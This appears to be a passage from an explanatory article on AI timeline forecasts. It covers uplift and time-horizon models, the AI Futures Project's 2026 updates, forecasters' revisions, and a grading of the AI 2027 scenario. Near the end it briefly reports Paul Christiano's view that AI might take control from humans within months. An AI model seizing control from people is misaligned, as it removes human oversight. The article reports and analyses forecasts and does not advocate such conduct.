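| Gain doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 10 | December 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

These dates span less than two years, much less than the range Kwa got by changing one input of the horizon-based model. The required uplift matters least. It is 32 in the full AI Futures Model, but the group lowered it to 20 because they thought 32 was somewhat too high.

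The present uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo chose 2 after considering METR's experiments (1.04 to 1.2), a survey of Anthropic's staff (4), and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (1.7 for AI research as a whole). Kwa's disputed estimate from Anthropic's code output also supports a figure of at least 2. When uplift is close to 1, small differences in it change the model's date a lot. An uplift of 1.04 gives April 2030, almost a year later than 1.2 does.

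The doubling time has the weakest support. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because the later survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he gave weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions. But the two surveys aren't really comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean.

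The group argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter as long as it hasn't grown. That is true if people always overstate the gain (the uplift minus 1) by the same factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by the same factor. If everyone reports 1.2 times their true speed, for example, the real uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.33, and the gain doubled almost six times in seven months instead of three and a half. A small, constant bias in the surveys can therefore change the measured growth rate a great deal.

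A reader of the update raised a different problem, asking why any speed-up, however large, would make a company willing to lose all its programmers. By Kwa's formula, if AI does 95% of the coding and people do the rest, the uplift is 20. This means the company would work at a twentieth of the speed without AI, but it still couldn't finish anything without people. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, including the last 5%. That is plausible, but the last 5% are the hardest tasks, and the growth in uplift so far comes from easier ones.

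The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and the group estimates that scores are now rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

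Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, because time on test tasks, engineers' speed and sales are quite different measurements. But all three methods feed into the same simulation of compute and research, so a mistake in the simulation would affect every date. The same people also chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results as they did so, but say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

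All of the group's dates since August are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow development has to add that delay separately.

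## How did forecasts move after new agent results?

Forecasters who follow agent results closely mostly pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The biggest change came in November 2026, when all the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's latest update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August one of them, Eli Lifland, had given only a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027.

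### Longer timelines in 2025

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November.

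*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and becoming superintelligent the same year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and his co-authors had later medians. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median if a forecaster also gives some probability to each of many later years. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as the date the group expected. Kokotajlo has said that METR's trend, which came out when the scenario was almost finished, explained little of his move to 2028.

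Greenblatt's update in August 2025 depended much more on time horizons. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had given a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered these to 15% and 45%, and now expected horizons to double about every 170 days. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so at that rate it would take 8.6 doublings, or four years, to reach a horizon of one working month. Redwood Research calculated that reaching it by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance. That would still leave only a year, until the start of 2029, for AI to go from month-long test tasks to all of AI research.

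The chance for 2033 fell by less because the same results also made it less likely that AI was about to stop improving. Although the big jump that Greenblatt had thought plausible hadn't come, progress was still somewhat faster than its historical rate. In a reply to a reader, published by Redwood Research (2025), Greenblatt wrote that most of the update didn't come from GPT-5, whose release was just a good occasion to write it up.

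In December, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it had rebuilt its model, not because of new agent results.

### Cotra's forecast lasts seven weeks

By then, programmers' opinions were changing. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. In October 2025, Karpathy said it would take a decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

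On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The longest so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra went a little higher in case the recent faster pace continued, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

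On 5 March, Cotra wrote that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because its confidence interval was so wide, and gave more weight to the underlying task results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

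The best horizon in METR's November update was about 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was therefore 0.7 doublings too low, though 40 hours was at the edge of the range she had given. Her March correction to 100 hours now looks like the larger error, at 1.3 doublings too high. The comparison isn't quite fair to the March guess, because METR's newer tasks are more open-ended than the ones Cotra had in mind, and agents might have a longer horizon on the older kind. Still, forecasters can easily overcorrect after missing in one direction. Cotra had some reason for caution in January, because her 2025 predictions for benchmark scores had mostly been too high.

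### Greenblatt changes course

Greenblatt reversed direction at about the same time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance that AI can do all AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from 15%. A footnote gives separate forecasts for two versions of this milestone: a 30% chance that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and about a 26% chance that losing them would hardly slow it down. The second version is closer to what Greenblatt had forecast in 2025.

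One reason for the change was that several new models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. Another was experiments with a scaffold Greenblatt had written. In these, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two very large software projects, after an hour or two of written guidance and a few reminders. The code was poor, but much of it worked.

An agent can easily check its results on these tasks. It can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt had expected agents' 50% horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. They now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and Greenblatt thought more than 100 times was plausible. Greenblatt had overlooked that easy checking helps both when a company trains the model and when the agent does the work.

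Greenblatt also found evidence for longer timelines. Agents still made poor choices when a task left room for judgement, and were improving at this more slowly. Tasks that are easy to check make up only a small part of AI research, so even superhuman performance on them might speed up research only moderately before something else held it back.

METR's latest trend accounts for about a quarter of the two-year change in Greenblatt's median for full automation, going by a reader's calculation in the comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The reader calculated that the trend would bring an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast in August. Greenblatt replied that the rest of the change came from expecting faster progress, more help from AI in doing the research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Those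 expectations were judgements, though Greenblatt's own experiments had informed them.

### Three updates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. These are its authors' median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast |
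| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecast changes mostly on measurements. They had switched to METR's revised suite and added the latest models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one.

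The simple formula for exponential growth can roughly estimate how far each change moved Kokotajlo's date. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching three work-years from there takes 68 months. The faster doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and the lower requirement then cuts it to 43. So nearly three-quarters of the change comes from the doubling time, which the group based on METR's data. The update mentions no lower requirement for Lifland, whose date moved about as far.

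Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming soon. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people there expecting it must count slightly in its favour.

The August update moved the dates by only about half a year, and Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter. The 80% ranges were still very wide, running from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland had adjusted the model's dates to be later, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. Lifland's forecast was also later than the model's in 2025, when the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and Lifland's median was 2030. By August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked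 more accurate.

Some of the shift in August may not reflect a change of opinion, because the new dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Earlier documents by Lifland and colleagues had implied that their dates allowed for one, although some of the forecasters hadn't been allowing for it.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. This estimate was the main reason Lifland and colleagues now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, the group's earliest median for that milestone had been Kokotajlo's, at the end of 2028. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

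Their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so either the model or the report of that speed-up may be wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance before the report should then give it a 25% chance afterward. To reach 50%, they would need to think METR's false alarm rate was about 3% instead of 10%.

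The forecasters decided that the model was wrong, though they couldn't tell which part. That is reasonable if they never fully believed the 4%, and their wide ranges in August suggest that they didn't. But the earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which treats the estimate as certain. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

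They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helped their work gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all draw on METR's report or on data from Anthropic.

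### How close is reality to AI 2027?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in their own scenario, AI 2027. For each prediction, they estimated how fast the world was moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Their overall estimate was 65% in February 2026. They raised it to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they averaged them.

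The scenario was published in April 2025, and in it AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months later, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Dividing by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace compared with AI 2027 | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

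In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later than those in the first row, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The individual measures behind the average differ widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed of a typical fast run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve on the graph shared with readers, which contained an error. A reader relying on that graph would have concluded that agents were falling behind, even though growth in the time horizon almost exactly matched the model's forecast.

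The prediction that missed by the most was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate, and that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. This was a strong objection in February, because everything after 2026 in the scenario depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue, another real-world measure, had since overtaken the prediction.

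The speed-up from AI is the number that matters most to the scenario and the hardest to measure. In February it was the measure furthest behind the scenario, but by November Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Some of that change is probably real, since Anthropic released Mythos Preview in between. But the low grade in February came mainly from a decision to revise the uplift for early 2025 downwards, and the high grade in November rests on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

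An early outside check gave a similar result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September. This took six months instead of five, or 83% of the predicted pace, though the post acknowledges that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

### Did anyone else change their mind?

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, shortened their timelines by about a year in the first half of 2026. In January, Wiblin would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July, Wiblin found that imaginable, and 2028 plausible. The main reasons were useful agents arriving about a year early, AI companies' revenue, Anthropic's reports of faster research, and evidence that running agents on long tasks was cheaper than Wiblin had thought. METR's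 trend wasn't one of the reasons, because horizons had kept doubling every four months, as Wiblin had expected.

After METR's report on Anthropic, more people moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel's interviews had been a leading source of arguments that AI still lacked something basic, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. By November, he thought AI might take control from humans within 6 to 12 months.

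Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He thinks many of these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying all year that their research was speeding up. That is too harsh on those who waited, because a company preparing to sell shares would probably describe its research as fast whether it was or not. METR's account is therefore stronger evidence than Anthropic's.

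Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) between 20 April and 11 May 2026, after Opus 4.6 but well before METR's report on Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives their median date for AGI as 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

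The same panel's short-term forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He reports that most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but agents reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, but the best score was 94% by September.

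AI researchers also seem to have underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

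The panel underestimated test results and revenue, but that doesn't necessarily mean its AGI date of 2050 is far too late. That date also depends on how well agents will do across nearly all non-physical work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. A forecaster can be badly wrong about how quickly agents improve at software and mathematics and still be right that other work will take much longer.

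The direction is clearer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that all had shortened their AGI timelines in recent years, though it considers none especially reliable.

### Were the earlier forecasts unreasonable?

The AI Futures Project's three updates in 2026 all moved its forecast dates earlier, after the previous update had moved them later. Forecasters who expect to have shorter timelines next month should shorten them today, so repeated changes in one direction can suggest that they are updating too slowly. Three such changes are weak evidence of this, because if each update were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

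Greenblatt's forecasts ended up almost where they started, moving from 25% to 15% and back to about 26%. This may seem like overreacting to every new model, but there is a way to check. If a forecast of p is well calibrated and the forecaster keeps updating until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to:

p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster is well calibrated, the squares of all later changes to a 25% forecast should add up to about 0.19 on average by the time the question resolves. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes, of 10 and 11 percentage points, add up to only 0.02, with almost three years left before the deadline. A forecaster who never made larger changes than these would be updating too little. Two changes are far too few to show that Greenblatt is well calibrated, but they don't suggest overreaction.

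The number of people who changed their forecasts in 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were mostly reacting to the same few models and the same METR report, and they read and sometimes defer to each other.

The low forecasts of 2025 also had a common cause. Todd explains that early that year, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to the old rate, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. Compromising is sensible when both trends are plausible, but the forecasts will be too low if the faster one continues. Dozens of forecasts for tests and time horizons may therefore have failed because of one uncertain judgment about the trend, which is a much less serious fault than dozens of separate mistakes.
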